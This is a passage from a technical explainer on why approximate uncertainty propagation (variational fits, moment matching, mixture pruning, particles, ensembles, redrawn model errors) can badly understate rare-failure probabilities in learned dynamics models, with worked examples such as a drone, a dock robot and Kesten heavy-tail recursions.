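The integrand is weighted by q(x), so a fit incurs a large penalty for putting probability where p has almost none, but almost no penalty for leaving out a region where p has some. In the drone example, a bell curve that covers only the group near the pad has a divergence of 0.001, while the moment-matched curve has a divergence of 3.8 because much of its probability falls in the empty space. The variational fit is therefore the narrow curve, which puts the chance of disaster at 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ from the first step. Even if half of all drones ended up 100 metres away, the best single bell curve would cover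 one group and ignore the other, with a divergence of only 0.69.

Moment matching minimizes the same divergence with p and q exchanged, KL(p‖q). This penalizes leaving out a region, but a single bell curve can only shift and widen to cover it, and it does so too little when the branch is rare. The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve to the height and curvature of the highest peak, gives almost the same narrow curve as the variational fit.

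These forecasts can also use a variational fit in their dynamics model. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen replaced PILCO's Gaussian process with a neural network and used variational inference to approximate the uncertainty about its weights. If such a fit leaves out a plausible set of weights, the forecast omits every rollout those weights would have produced.

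A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, can represent the drone example exactly with two components. But if each component splits in two at every step, there are more than a million after 20 steps. Programs therefore reduce the number by pruning or merging. Pruning deletes the components with small weights, so it removes the rare branches. Merging replaces several components with one that has their combined mean and variance, which for the drone's two components gives back the single curve with a standard deviation of 3.3 metres.

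Small deletions can add up over many steps. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of entering a state it cannot recover from, and the program deletes every component with a weight below 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 steps, the true chance of disaster is about 1%, but the program deletes the disastrous branch each time it appears, so its estimate of that chance is zero. A running total of the deleted weight would reveal the problem, but the program loses this information if it only rescales the remaining weights to add up to one.

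### Particles instead of a bell curve

Particle methods follow a set of simulated states, called particles, each of which takes its own random path through the model. They don't have to assume a shape for the distribution of states. If the possible futures split into two groups, the particles can split too.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, compared particles with moment matching in PETS, a form of model predictive control that planned with an ensemble of five neural networks and 20 particles. The moment-matching version fitted a bell curve to the predictions at each step and drew new particles from it.

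The tasks were the cart and pole, two robot-arm tasks and the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. Moment matching was competitive on the simpler tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) lists the rewards from these experiments. On the cart and pole, moment matching scored 181 and particles scored 183. On the half-cheetah, moment matching scored 200 and particles scored 7,100. A version that followed only the average prediction scored 5,700 on the half-cheetah, so ignoring uncertainty worked much better there than propagating a poorly shaped distribution. Overall, however, Chua and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty.

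Rewards are averages, so they do not measure how well a method predicts rare failures. If a branch that leads to failure has a probability of 0.1%, there is a 98% chance that none of the 20 particles enters it.

Shahid and Fleming tested the forecasts on five simulated systems, including a predator-prey model, each at three noise levels. They checked how often the outcome fell inside central prediction intervals ranging from 10% to 90%. With moment matching, the actual rate differed from the intended one by about 27 percentage points (root mean square), compared with 9 for particles. The moment-matched intervals were also much narrower, with an average width of 3.63 compared with 11.48 for particles. In two of the five systems, however, moment matching was better calibrated than particles at the highest noise level.

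These results concern the middle of the distribution, not its tail. They also do not isolate the effect of the bell curve, because the moment-matching version pools all the networks' predictions at every step. Pooling makes a network's persistent error act like fresh noise, which can by itself make long forecasts too narrow.

### Why one peak can help learning

Gal and colleagues argue that moment matching helps learning. Their version of PILCO used particles, but at every step it fitted a bell curve to them and drew new particles from that curve. When they repeated the experiment of swinging up and balancing a pole without the bell curve, the controller held the pole upright for half a second, lost it and had to swing it up again. It did not improve on this within 100 rounds of learning.

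The particles had split into two groups, one swinging clockwise and the other anticlockwise. At one point half were at an angle of 0 and half at 2π. Both angles mean the pole is upright, so the expected cost was low. Moment matching fits one bell curve to both groups. Its mean is at π, where the pole hangs straight down, and almost every particle drawn from it has a high cost. Moment matching thus penalizes controllers whose particles split, and Gal and colleagues regard such a split as a frequent sign that control is about to fail. They add that moment matching smooths the cost as a function of the controller's settings, which makes a good controller easier to find. With moment matching, their method reached a cost 25% lower than the original PILCO did.

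This benefit depends on both groups being large. In the pole experiment the two groups were equal, so the matched curve was very different from either. A branch with 0.1% probability barely changes the mean and only moderately widens the curve. If only the disaster itself carries a high penalty, as with a drone more than 50 metres out, the matched curve adds no noticeable penalty. The same approximation can therefore discourage an even split during training and still miss a rare disaster in a safety check.

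Later work suggests that learning does not need the bell curve. Amadio and colleagues review two earlier attempts to run PILCO with particles. One gave unsatisfactory results, which its developers blamed on an optimizer that got stuck in poor solutions. The other performed about as well as PILCO after its developers changed how it estimated the effect of each controller setting on the cost.

Amadio and colleagues then built MC-PILCO, which normally follows 400 particles and never fits a bell curve to them. To make learning easier, they used a penalty that rises more gradually with distance from the goal and randomly switched off parts of the controller during training (dropout). In 50 runs on the cart and pole, all of their controllers succeeded by the fifth trial, compared with 42% of PILCO's. Without dropout, 82% succeeded, and with a steeper penalty as well, 70% did. Both rates are well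 above PILCO's, but the two methods also used different optimizers, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from abandoning moment matching.

Another of their tests addressed the split more directly. They made the cart's starting position very uncertain, so the best direction for the first push depended on where the cart was. PILCO rarely found a working controller under these conditions, so they used a run in which it had. They tested both methods from nine positions between 2 metres left and 2 metres right of the centre. MC-PILCO pushed in different directions depending on the starting position and balanced the pole every time. PILCO always pushed the same way and failed when the cart started far from the centre.

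Both groups of futures were common here, so a few hundred particles were enough to represent them. If a branch has a probability of 0.1%, there is a 67% chance that none of 400 particles follows it.

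## How can mild disturbances at each step build a heavy tail?

Even with exactly the right mean and variance, and no rare branch to leave out, a bell curve can understate the chance of a disaster if the state's distribution has a heavy tail. Heavy-tailed disturbances can produce such a tail, but ordinary disturbances also produce one if they multiply the state and compound over many steps.

### A random multiplier

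The dock robot's steering left exactly nine tenths of its deviation after every step. Suppose the wheels' grip varies, so that this fraction varies too:

Xₜ₊₁ = AₜXₜ + Bₜ

A multiplies the current deviation, and B adds to it, as the bumps in the floor did. Both take new random values at each step, independent of earlier steps, so this model doesn't cover a lasting error in A. If log A is negative on average, deviations tend to shrink, but B keeps them from shrinking to zero, and the distribution of X converges to a fixed one.

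Harry Kesten described the tail of this long-run distribution in 1973, and Charles Goldie later simplified the proof in one dimension. Kevei (2015), in *A note on the Kesten-Grincevičius-Goldie theorem*, gives the result for A ≥ 0. If there is a positive number a for which

E[Aᵃ] = 1

then, for large x, P(X > x) is close to c₊x⁻ᵃ and P(X < −x) is close to c₋x⁻ᵃ, where at least one of the two constants is positive. If A can be negative, |A| takes its place in the equation. The theorem has four further conditions:

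- E[Aᵃ log⁺A] is finite, where log⁺A is log A or zero, whichever is larger.
- E|B|ᵃ is finite, which is true of any light-tailed B.
- There is no value of x for which Ax + B always equals x.
- The possible values of log A are not all multiples of a single number.

When X is very large, B hardly matters, so the next state is roughly AX. If P(X > x) = cx⁻ᵃ, then P(AX > x) = E[c(x/A)⁻ᵃ] = cx⁻ᵃE[Aᵃ]. The long-run distribution stays the same from one step to the next, so the exponent a must satisfy E[Aᵃ] = 1.

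If A never exceeds 1 and B has a light tail, the tail of X shrinks at least exponentially. If A sometimes exceeds 1, X can have a power-law tail even though it shrinks on most steps and B follows a bell curve. *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (2016) shows that without the condition on the values of log A, the tail can be irregular instead of following a smooth power law.

### An example with exponent 3

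Let log A be normal with mean −0.075 and variance 0.05, and let B be standard normal. A typical multiplier is then 0.93, but about 37% of multipliers exceed 1. For a normal log A,

E[Aᵃ] = exp(−0.075a + 0.025a²)

which equals 1 at a = 3.

Moment matching shows no sign of trouble on this system. The mean stays at zero, and the variance follows vₜ₊₁ = E[A²]vₜ + 1 = 0.951vₜ + 1, which settles at 20.5. Both figures are exact, and the matched bell curve has a standard deviation of 4.5.

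The constant in the power law can also be calculated. *Introduction to statistical models and non-extensive statistics* derives the long-run distribution for a continuous-time version of the recursion. With the numbers above, its density is proportional to (1 + x²/20)⁻². This is a scaled Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the heavy-tailed distribution compared with a bell curve in the first section, and it gives P(X > x) ≈ 19/x³ for large x. Goldie's general formula for the constant also gives about 19 for the original recursion.

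| Threshold | Long-run chance that X exceeds it | Chance according to the matched bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 80 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 3 × 10⁶⁹ |

Each doubling of the threshold divides the true chance by about 8, but the first doubling divides the bell curve's estimate by ten trillion. Linearization does even worse, putting the chance of exceeding 20 at about 1 in 24 trillion. Its nominal path stays at zero, where changes in the multiplier have no effect, so it leaves out their contribution to the variance.

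*Power-law tails from multiplicative noise* points out that even the smallest random variation in the multiplier turns a bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail. In practice, a very small variation may not matter. If the dock robot's factor of 0.9 varied by 1% from step to step, the tail's exponent would be above 2,000. The variation would have as much effect as the bumps only at deviations of more than a metre, well past the edge of the dock, which is 10.9 cm from the line. In the example with exponent 3, the two effects are equal at a deviation of 4.5.

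### How the tail builds up over a rollout

Sornette and Cont, in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*, explain the mechanism using the logarithm of the state. Far from zero, log X is a random walk that drifts downwards, and B pushes it back up whenever X gets too close to zero. The walk therefore keeps getting new chances to make a long climb. Doubling X takes the same climb in log X whether X starts at 20 or at 40, so each time a high threshold doubles, X is about eight times less likely to exceed it.

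Goldie's proof also shows how X typically climbs. It weights the probability of each value of A by Aᵃ, which gives a new probability distribution because E[Aᵃ] = 1. In the example, this changes the mean of log A from −0.075 to +0.075 and leaves its variance unchanged. During a typical climb, X therefore grows by about 8% per step, which requires shocks to log A that average only 0.67 standard deviations. A single shock of that size is common, but shocks rarely average that much over the roughly 28 steps X needs to rise from 5 to 40.

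Such a climb takes time, so the power law is incomplete at any finite horizon. Buraczewski, Collamore and colleagues (2014), in *Large deviation estimates for exceedance times of perpetuity sequences*, show that for a high level u it typically takes about

ln u / E[Aᵃ log A]

steps. The denominator here is 0.075, which gives about 40 steps for a level of 20 and 9 more for each doubling. After T steps, the power law therefore extends to roughly exp(0.075T), or about 40 after 50 steps and 1,800 after 100. Beyond that point the tail falls off faster, like that of a log-normal distribution, as Sornette and Cont found. Damek and Mentemeier (2024), in *Analysing heavy-tail properties of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove for a broad class of such recursions that the tail at any fixed step is lighter than in the long run. This offers little reassurance in the example, because all the thresholds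 in the table are well within the range that the power law covers after 100 steps.

### Exponents of 2 or less

A power law with an exponent of 2 or less has infinite variance, so the variance computed by moment matching cannot converge to a finite value. Damek and Mentemeier show that the average of |X|ᵃ grows in proportion to the number of steps. If a = 2 and the mean is zero, this average is the variance, and it increases by exactly 1 per step when B is standard normal.

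When the exponent is below 2, the variance grows exponentially. Suppose the mean of log A is −0.025 instead of −0.075, which gives an exponent of 1. After 200 steps from a start at zero, the matched bell curve has a standard deviation of about 655 and gives an 88% chance of being more than 100 from zero. The true chance is at most about 3%, and at least half of all rollouts are within about 4.5 of zero. The calculated variance is correct at step 200, but a few enormous values account for almost all of it. The method can therefore greatly overestimate the chance of a moderately large deviation when the exponent is 1, even though it greatly underestimates the tail when the exponent is 3.

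### Time to leave a safe region

A system that runs long enough will eventually move any given distance from zero, so operators may care more about how long it stays within a safe distance R. Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025), in *Exit Time Analysis for Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, show that the mean time to leave this range grows roughly as Rᵃ if the system contracts in the long run, which in one dimension means that log |A| is negative on average. If log |A| is positive on average, the mean time grows only as log R. The growth rate is still an open question when the average is zero.

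Their general theorem allows an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of R. For a one-dimensional system with an exponent of at least 2, they prove that the mean time lies between two fixed multiples of Rᵃ. In the example with exponent 3, doubling the safe distance therefore makes the system last about eight times as long. For the original dock robot, with its fixed steering, doubling the distance to the edge would cut the chance of being past it at a late step from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²¹. An engineer who trusts the bell curve would greatly overestimate how much protection a wider safety margin gives.

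### An example from machine learning

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. At each step, it measures the slope of the error on a small random batch of data and moves the parameters a short distance downhill. In linear regression, the parameters' deviation from their best values follows the random recursion exactly, because the batch determines both the multiplier and the added noise.

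Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, argued that the long-run distribution of the parameters can be heavy-tailed, and can even have infinite variance, when the data follow a bell curve. Larger steps, smaller batches or a more sharply curved error surface make the tail heavier.

Suppose a model has one parameter, each batch contains a single input z drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the step size is η. The multiplier is then A = 1 − ηz², and E[A²] = 1 − 2η + 3η². This equals 1 when η = 2/3, so the exponent there is 2. At a step size of 0.38, the exponent is about 4. Using batches of four doubles the step size at which the variance becomes infinite, to 4/3.

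In *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) extended the theory to nonlinear models and other training algorithms. They assume that the algorithm contracts on average but sometimes expands large deviations. Damek and Mentemeier later pointed out gaps in the proofs by Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, but established the main results under other conditions.

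The evidence is weaker for neural networks. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues report supporting experiments, but Damek and Mentemeier caution that the linear recursion approximates a neural network's training only near a minimum of the error. A tail concerns large excursions away from that minimum. Theoretical studies also usually assume that training uses each data point only once. According to *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with mini-batching and infinite variance* (2026), it is unclear what "heavy tails" would mean if training reuses a fixed dataset.

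### One huge disturbance

Heavy-tailed disturbances produce extreme outcomes differently. Let S be the sum of T independent steps, each with mean μ and a power-law tail with an exponent above 2. For a sufficiently high threshold s,

P(S > s) ≈ T × P(one step > s − Tμ)

This is the single-big-jump principle. A huge total most likely comes from one huge step while the others are of typical size, and any of the T steps can be the huge one. With light-tailed steps, a huge total usually comes instead from many steps that are each somewhat larger than usual.

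If each of 100 steps follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 10. The probability that a single step exceeds 100 is about 2 in 10 million, so by the principle, the probability that the total exceeds 100 is about 1 in 47,000. Under a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the total, that probability is less than 1 in 10²³.

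The bell curve can be a poor estimate of a rare outcome's probability even when the central limit theorem applies. The theorem shows that the sum of many independent steps with finite variance is approximately normal. At any fixed number of standard deviations, the difference between the true probability and the bell curve's shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. But when both probabilities are tiny, a small difference between them can still be a large relative error. An error of 0.001 hardly matters for a probability of 50%, but it is a thousand times larger than a probability of one in a million.

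For the steps in this example, the single-jump estimate exceeds the bell curve's beyond about 3.2 standard deviations with 100 steps, 4.0 with 10,000 steps, and 4.6 with a million. So even after a million steps, the bell curve is unreliable at 4.75 standard deviations, where it gives a probability of one in a million. The single-jump principle generally applies when the distance between the threshold and the expected total is much larger than √(T log T). Sudden large moves in financial markets are a familiar reason for needing it.

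A system that corrects its deviations is still vulnerable to a single jump. Suppose the dock robot has its original steering factor of 0.9, but its bumps have this heavy tail and the same standard deviation of 1 cm as before. A bump that occurred j steps ago now contributes 0.9ʲ times its original size. Adding up the chances that any one past bump still puts the robot over the edge gives

P(X > x) ≈ P(W > x) / (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 3.7 × P(W > x)

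For the edge at 10.9 cm, this is about 1 in 1,700, compared with one in a million for bell-curve bumps.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients*, prove a similar result for nonlinear SGD when the step size is small and the noise has a tail exponent between 1 and 2. An extreme error comes from one large shock that the algorithm has not yet corrected. Larger batches reduce the chance of extreme errors only slowly. With an exponent of 1.5, a given extreme error is a quarter as likely with a batch of 16 as with a batch of one.

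If the multiplier A is random and the added disturbances are heavy-tailed, the tail of X is usually as heavy as the heavier of two tails, the disturbances' own and the one the multiplier would produce from mild disturbances. Kevei cites a theorem by Grey for disturbances with a power-law tail of exponent κ. If E[A^κ] is below 1 and slightly higher moments of A are finite, X has the same tail exponent as the disturbances.

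### How much data a step's tail requires

The single-jump formula requires the probability of a step so large that it may never have occurred in the data. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2023) studies models that draw steps at random from N past observations. Such a model cannot produce a step larger than the largest one observed. In the example of 100 heavy-tailed steps, the largest of 10,000 observations is typically about 15. A total above 100 usually requires one step of nearly 100, so the model rules out the usual way the disaster happens.

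Huang and colleagues prove that if the largest possible step in the model is too small compared with the distance to the threshold, the estimate misses almost the entire probability of exceeding it. They also estimate how much data is needed, though they caution that this argument is not fully rigorous. If the sum of n heavy-tailed steps exceeds the threshold with true probability p, the number of observations must be well above n/p. Light-tailed steps need far fewer because a large total depends on moderately large steps, which the data contain. With 100 exponentially distributed steps and a probability of one in ten million, their formula gives about 1,400 observations, compared with more than a billion for heavy-tailed steps.

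Their simulations support the contrast. With ten steps and a true probability of about 1 in 100,000, a thousand observations gave usable estimates when the steps were light-tailed. For heavy-tailed steps, even 100,000 observations led to severe underestimates, and a million worked about as well as a thousand had for light-tailed steps. With 100 steps and a true probability of about 1 in 10 million, more than three quarters of the estimates for the heaviest tails were still close to zero after 100 million observations.

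Approximate propagation can understate rare outcomes even when the steps have no power-law tail. In these tests, log-normal steps, whose tail is lighter than any power law, led to worse underestimates than steps from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail.

The usual error bars gave little indication of how unreliable the estimates were. Huang and colleagues used the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. For bell-curve steps and a true probability of about 1 in 100,000, the 95% intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time, even with 100 observations. Their extreme width showed that the estimate was unreliable. For steps with a power-law tail of exponent 4, the intervals contained the true value far too rarely with fewer than ten million observations, because no resample can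 contain a step larger than the largest one in the data.

Fitting a standard tail curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the largest observations helped in most cases but could introduce a bias. In one test that fitted the curve to the top 5% of the data, the share of 95% intervals containing the true value fell from 90% with 10,000 observations to 27% with 100,000 and zero with a million. This happened because more data narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate. With the curve fitted to only the top 0.5%, 97% of the intervals contained the true value at a million observations.

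For heavy-tailed steps, a step-by-step model may therefore save little data compared with testing the whole system. The model requires n/p observations, which is the number of steps in 1/p complete rollouts, and it takes roughly that many rollouts to see one failure. Huang and colleagues recommend first checking whether the data are heavy-tailed. In their tests, 10,000 observations were often enough for this check, although the estimated exponents did not reliably show which tails were heaviest. If the tail is heavy and more data are unavailable, they advise decision-makers to allow for a substantial underestimate.

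## What happens when a lasting model error is redrawn at every step?

A persistent model error keeps pushing the state the same way over a long rollout, whereas noise that changes at every step partly cancels out. Many forecasting methods redraw the model's error at every step as if it were noise, so their forecasts can be far too narrow even if every one-step prediction is right.

### One offset or many

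Suppose a system follows

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95 Xₜ + θ

where θ is an unknown offset with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If θ stays the same throughout the rollout, X settles at the point where X = 0.95X + θ, which is 20θ. The long-run variance is therefore 400σ².

If the forecaster draws a new θ at every step, the variance follows vₜ₊₁ = 0.9025vₜ + σ² and settles at 10.3σ². The true variance is 39 times larger, so the forecast standard deviation is too small by a factor of 6.2. An outcome three true standard deviations above the mean therefore appears to be 18.7 standard deviations above it.

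The forecast leaves out the covariance between the state and the offset. With a lasting offset, the variance follows

vₜ₊₁ = 0.9025vₜ + σ² + 1.9 Cov(Xₜ, θ)

A positive offset has already raised X by the time it is added again, so the covariance between the two is positive. In the long run this covariance equals 20σ², and the three terms sum to 361σ² + σ² + 38σ² = 400σ². Redrawing the offset at every step makes the covariance zero, which removes the last term.

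The table follows an event three true standard deviations above the mean, which has a true chance of 1 in 740 at every horizon.

| Steps | True standard deviation | Standard deviation with redrawn offset | Forecast chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ | 1σ | 1 in 740 |
| 10 | 8.0σ | 2.6σ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 50 | 18.5σ | 3.2σ | 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| Long run | 20σ | 3.2σ | 10⁻⁷⁸ |

The two standard deviations agree after one step, so checking the spread of one-step predictions cannot reveal the problem. If nothing pulls the state back (a factor of 1 instead of 0.95), the true standard deviation after T steps is Tσ while the forecast gives √T σ, so the gap grows without limit.

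Ordinary noise weakens the effect but does not remove it. Suppose a misaligned wheel pushes the dock robot sideways by the same unknown amount at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. The offset accounts for only 4% of the variance of a one-step prediction, but it raises the long-run variance from 5.26 to 9.26. The chance of being past the edge at a late step is then about 1 in 5,900, while a forecaster who redraws the offset at every step calculates about 1 in 630,000.

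### The independence assumption

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, traced this error to the assumption, standard in forecasting with Gaussian processes, that model errors at different steps are uncorrelated. A Gaussian process describes how wrong the model may be at a state x, and its covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′) describes how the errors at two states x and x′ vary together. Over a rollout, these covariances fill a matrix with one row and one column per step. Step-by-step methods keep the diagonal and set everything else to zero. PILCO does this when it adds the average one-step uncertainty E[v(Xₜ)] to the variance at each step, as if that uncertainty were unrelated to earlier errors.

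The effect of redrawing the error depends on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which the model's errors stay similar. If a rollout stays within one length scale, the error is nearly constant. If each step covers many length scales, successive errors are almost unrelated, so redrawing them does little harm.

Hewing and colleagues illustrated the two cases with four simple systems, in which wₖ is ordinary noise:

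- Constant offset: xₖ₊₁ = 0.95xₖ + θ + wₖ
- Fresh offset at each step: xₖ₊₁ = 0.95xₖ + θₖ + wₖ
- Constant error in the gain: xₖ₊₁ = (0.95 + θ)xₖ + wₖ
- Fresh error in the gain at each step: xₖ₊₁ = (0.95 + θₖ)xₖ

Across 20,000 simulated trajectories, the spread was much wider when the error was constant than when it was redrawn at every step, for both kinds of error. Constant and redrawn errors give the same one-step predictions, so a forecast that assumes errors are independent between steps predicts the same spread for both. These forecasts therefore greatly underestimated the spread in both systems with a constant error.

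A lasting error in the gain can be worse than a lasting offset, because it can make the system unstable. Suppose the gain error has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The true gain then has a 4.8% chance of being above 1, in which case deviations grow without limit. If the forecaster redraws the gain at every step, the forecast misses this possibility, and the standard deviation of X settles at 3.2. The redrawn gain gives X a power-law tail, but the tail's exponent is above 100, so it hardly matters.

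### Correcting the linear forecast

Hewing and colleagues proposed a version of linearization that keeps the whole covariance matrix. As usual, it follows a nominal path m₀, m₁, … and uses the slope of the dynamics along it. For a system with a constant slope of 0.95, the model's error contributes

Σᵢ Σⱼ 0.95ᵀ⁻¹⁻ⁱ 0.95ᵀ⁻¹⁻ʲ k(mᵢ, mⱼ)

to the variance after T steps, where i and j run from 0 to T − 1. If the error is a constant offset, every k(mᵢ, mⱼ) equals σ² and the sum approaches 400σ². If only the terms with i = j remain, it approaches 10.3σ².

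The correction was almost perfect for both systems with an offset but had significant errors for both with an uncertain gain. A gain error has no effect when the state is zero, so the calculated model uncertainty vanishes as the nominal path approaches zero, even though many actual trajectories are far from zero.

Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, extended the analysis to continuous time. They considered a system that obeys dX/dt = −aX + B, where B is an unknown constant with variance β. The true long-run variance is β/a². A program that simulates the system in steps of length h and treats B as independent of the current state gets

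(β/a²) × ah/(2 − ah)

With ah = 0.05, the second factor is 1/39, as in the example above. Halving the step reduces it to 1/79, and the predicted variance shrinks towards zero as the step does. Shorter steps therefore make the uncertainty estimate worse here, even though they usually make a simulation more accurate. Using the exact solution over each step gives a similar factor, tanh(ah/2), so coarse numerical steps are not the cause.

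Their remedy approximates the learned model by a series of linear pieces and adds the missing covariance between the state and the model. They tested it on a nonlinear system with a model learned from nine data points, using 5,000 sampled functions and 150 starting values as the reference. The corrected standard deviation was only slightly below the reference. The older method's results differed substantially from it, and shorter steps made them worse. The correction failed near an unstable point, where the sampled trajectories split into two groups and the linear method followed only one. The unusually large standard deviation early in the forecast was a warning sign.

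Ridderbusch and colleagues think that earlier multi-step forecasts have probably underestimated uncertainty, but that extra data may partly mask the error. Shorter steps often come with more frequent measurements, which reduce the uncertainty about the model.

### Using one model for a whole rollout

Sampling avoids the assumption that model error is redrawn at every step if each rollout uses one possible version of the dynamics from start to finish. The most direct way is to draw a whole function from the Gaussian process for each rollout and simulate with it, redrawing only the noise at each step. Over many rollouts, the spread of outcomes reflects both the noise and the uncertainty about the dynamics.

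A function has infinitely many values, so a program cannot draw them all. It can draw values on a fine grid, but the grid becomes too large when the state has many coordinates. Hewing and colleagues instead wrote the function as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as cosine waves, and drew the weights once per rollout. Ten basis functions gave results almost indistinguishable from exact simulation, but the researchers expect complex applications to need hundreds or a few thousand.

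The exact method draws the function only where the rollout goes:

1. Draw the first new state from the model's prediction.
2. Add the simulated transition to the data, as if someone had observed it, and update the model.
3. Draw the next state from the updated model, and repeat until the horizon.
4. Discard the simulated data before starting another rollout.

In the offset example without noise, the first step reveals θ, and every later step uses the same value. With noise, each simulated transition reveals a little more about θ, so later steps stay consistent with earlier ones.

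The exact method becomes expensive over long horizons, because each new state depends on all the earlier ones.

| Method | Cost of a horizon ten times as long |
|---|---|
| Linearization with independent errors | 10 times |
| Linearization with the full covariance matrix | 100 times |
| Conditioning each rollout on its own past | 1,000 times |
| Drawing a function from a fixed set of basis functions | 10 times |

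*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024) builds this conditioning into a controller's optimization. The optimizer uses a finite number of sampled functions and draws their values and slopes as needed.

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) gives a sufficient number of samples for at least one sampled function to be close to the true dynamics with high probability. If each sample has a chance of at least q of being close enough, the chance that all N samples miss is at most (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 samples reduce that chance to 5% or less. A tighter tolerance makes q smaller, so it requires more samples. The result is useful for a controller that must be safe under every sampled function, but one sample close to the true dynamics is not enough to estimate the probability of failure.

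### Ensembles of neural networks

With an ensemble, the remedy is for each particle to keep one network for the whole rollout. PETS, which uses five networks, has two variants. In TS1, each particle picks a network at random at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network until the horizon. Chua and colleagues reasoned that TS∞ fits a system whose true dynamics do not change over time. TS∞ also separates noise, measured by the spread among particles that use the same network, from uncertainty about the model, measured by the differences between the networks' average predictions.

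In the offset example, each network has its own value of θ. Switching networks at every step averages these values out, while keeping the same network lets its offset build up to 20θ.

Even if each particle keeps the same network throughout a rollout, five networks are too few to estimate a tail probability. If a disaster requires an offset at least three standard deviations above the mean, there is a 99.3% chance that none of five independently drawn offsets is that large. Adding particles does not help, because they share the same five offsets.

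Not all methods redraw the model at every step. Shahid and Fleming kept each particle with one network in their calibration tests. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues also sample one model from an ensemble and use it for the whole rollout, typically 64 to 512 steps. They stop a rollout early if the networks disagree too much. This protects a learning program from bad data, but in a safety estimate it could cut off rollouts just as they enter the unfamiliar states where failures occur.

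Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) report in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that most recent methods of this kind use trajectory sampling, which they describe as redrawing the model's parameters at every step. They object that redrawing makes rollouts vary too much. It can do this and still understate rare catastrophic outcomes, because one real robot has one fixed error. Its rollouts differ only because of noise, but the forecast may be centred in the wrong place for all of them. They remove the estimated model uncertainty from their rollouts to make the training data more realistic, and justify this by assuming that the model's bias is negligible, which a safety estimate cannot take for granted.

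### Why the assumption persists

Scampicchio and colleagues warn that ignoring correlations between steps "can severely deteriorate" the estimated uncertainty, depending on the source of that uncertainty. Most of the propagation methods they review still ignore them. Training a separate model for each number of steps ahead avoids feeding uncertain predictions back into the model, but these models become harder to learn as the horizon grows, so predictive controllers mostly repeat a one-step model. Scampicchio and colleagues also cover the sampling remedies, but note that they become computationally demanding over long horizons.

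Simple step-by-step propagation is still used. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) linearizes the model's mean prediction and carries forward only the variance of each state variable, because this is fast.

### Errors that every model shares

Keeping one model per rollout helps only with errors on which the sampled models differ. If every network in an ensemble was trained on data from the same faulty sensor, they may all have the same offset. The offset then builds up in every rollout, but the rollouts still agree with one another.

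Suppose the ensemble's average offset differs from the true offset because of two independent, equally large errors, one that varies between networks and one that all the networks share. The forecast includes only the first, so its standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2. An event with a true chance of 1 in 740 then gets a forecast chance of about 1 in 90,000, even if each rollout uses a single network throughout. Adding networks only makes the estimate of the variation between them more precise. Gaussian processes have the same limitation. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* assumes that the true dynamics belong to the space of functions defined by the kernel, and its guarantee does not cover systems outside that space.

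Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured both problems in a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator's five predictors each share 89% of their parameters with the others. The released program feeds the average of the five predictions back to all of them at every step. This erases their accumulated differences, so their spread at step 100 reflects only one step of disagreement. In the offset example, this averaging would make the standard deviation 20 times too small in the long run, compared with 6.2 times when the error is redrawn at every step.

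The band within one predicted standard deviation of the mean should contain about 68% of outcomes. After 100 steps, the released program's band contained 4.6%. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. The propagation method alone cannot account for most of the remaining shortfall, because after one step the predictors' disagreement was already 8.3 times smaller than their error.

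Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on unseen recordings. With separate rollouts, five predictors with a shared network reached 46% coverage, and five fully independent ones reached 60%. This comparison used only four trajectories, and the independent ensemble had 3.5 times as many parameters, so independence may not explain the whole gain. All the data came from one robot with one gait.

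Disagreement between predictors can even fall while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn a compact description of a simulated robot from camera images and predict how that description will change. It measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five predictors along 50-step rollouts in four tasks. In rollouts that began in unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The model seemed to pull its rollouts towards situations that were common in training, where the predictors agreed. Its predicted rewards were also systematically too high. A safety check based on disagreement would have rated these forecasts as more reliable as they got worse.

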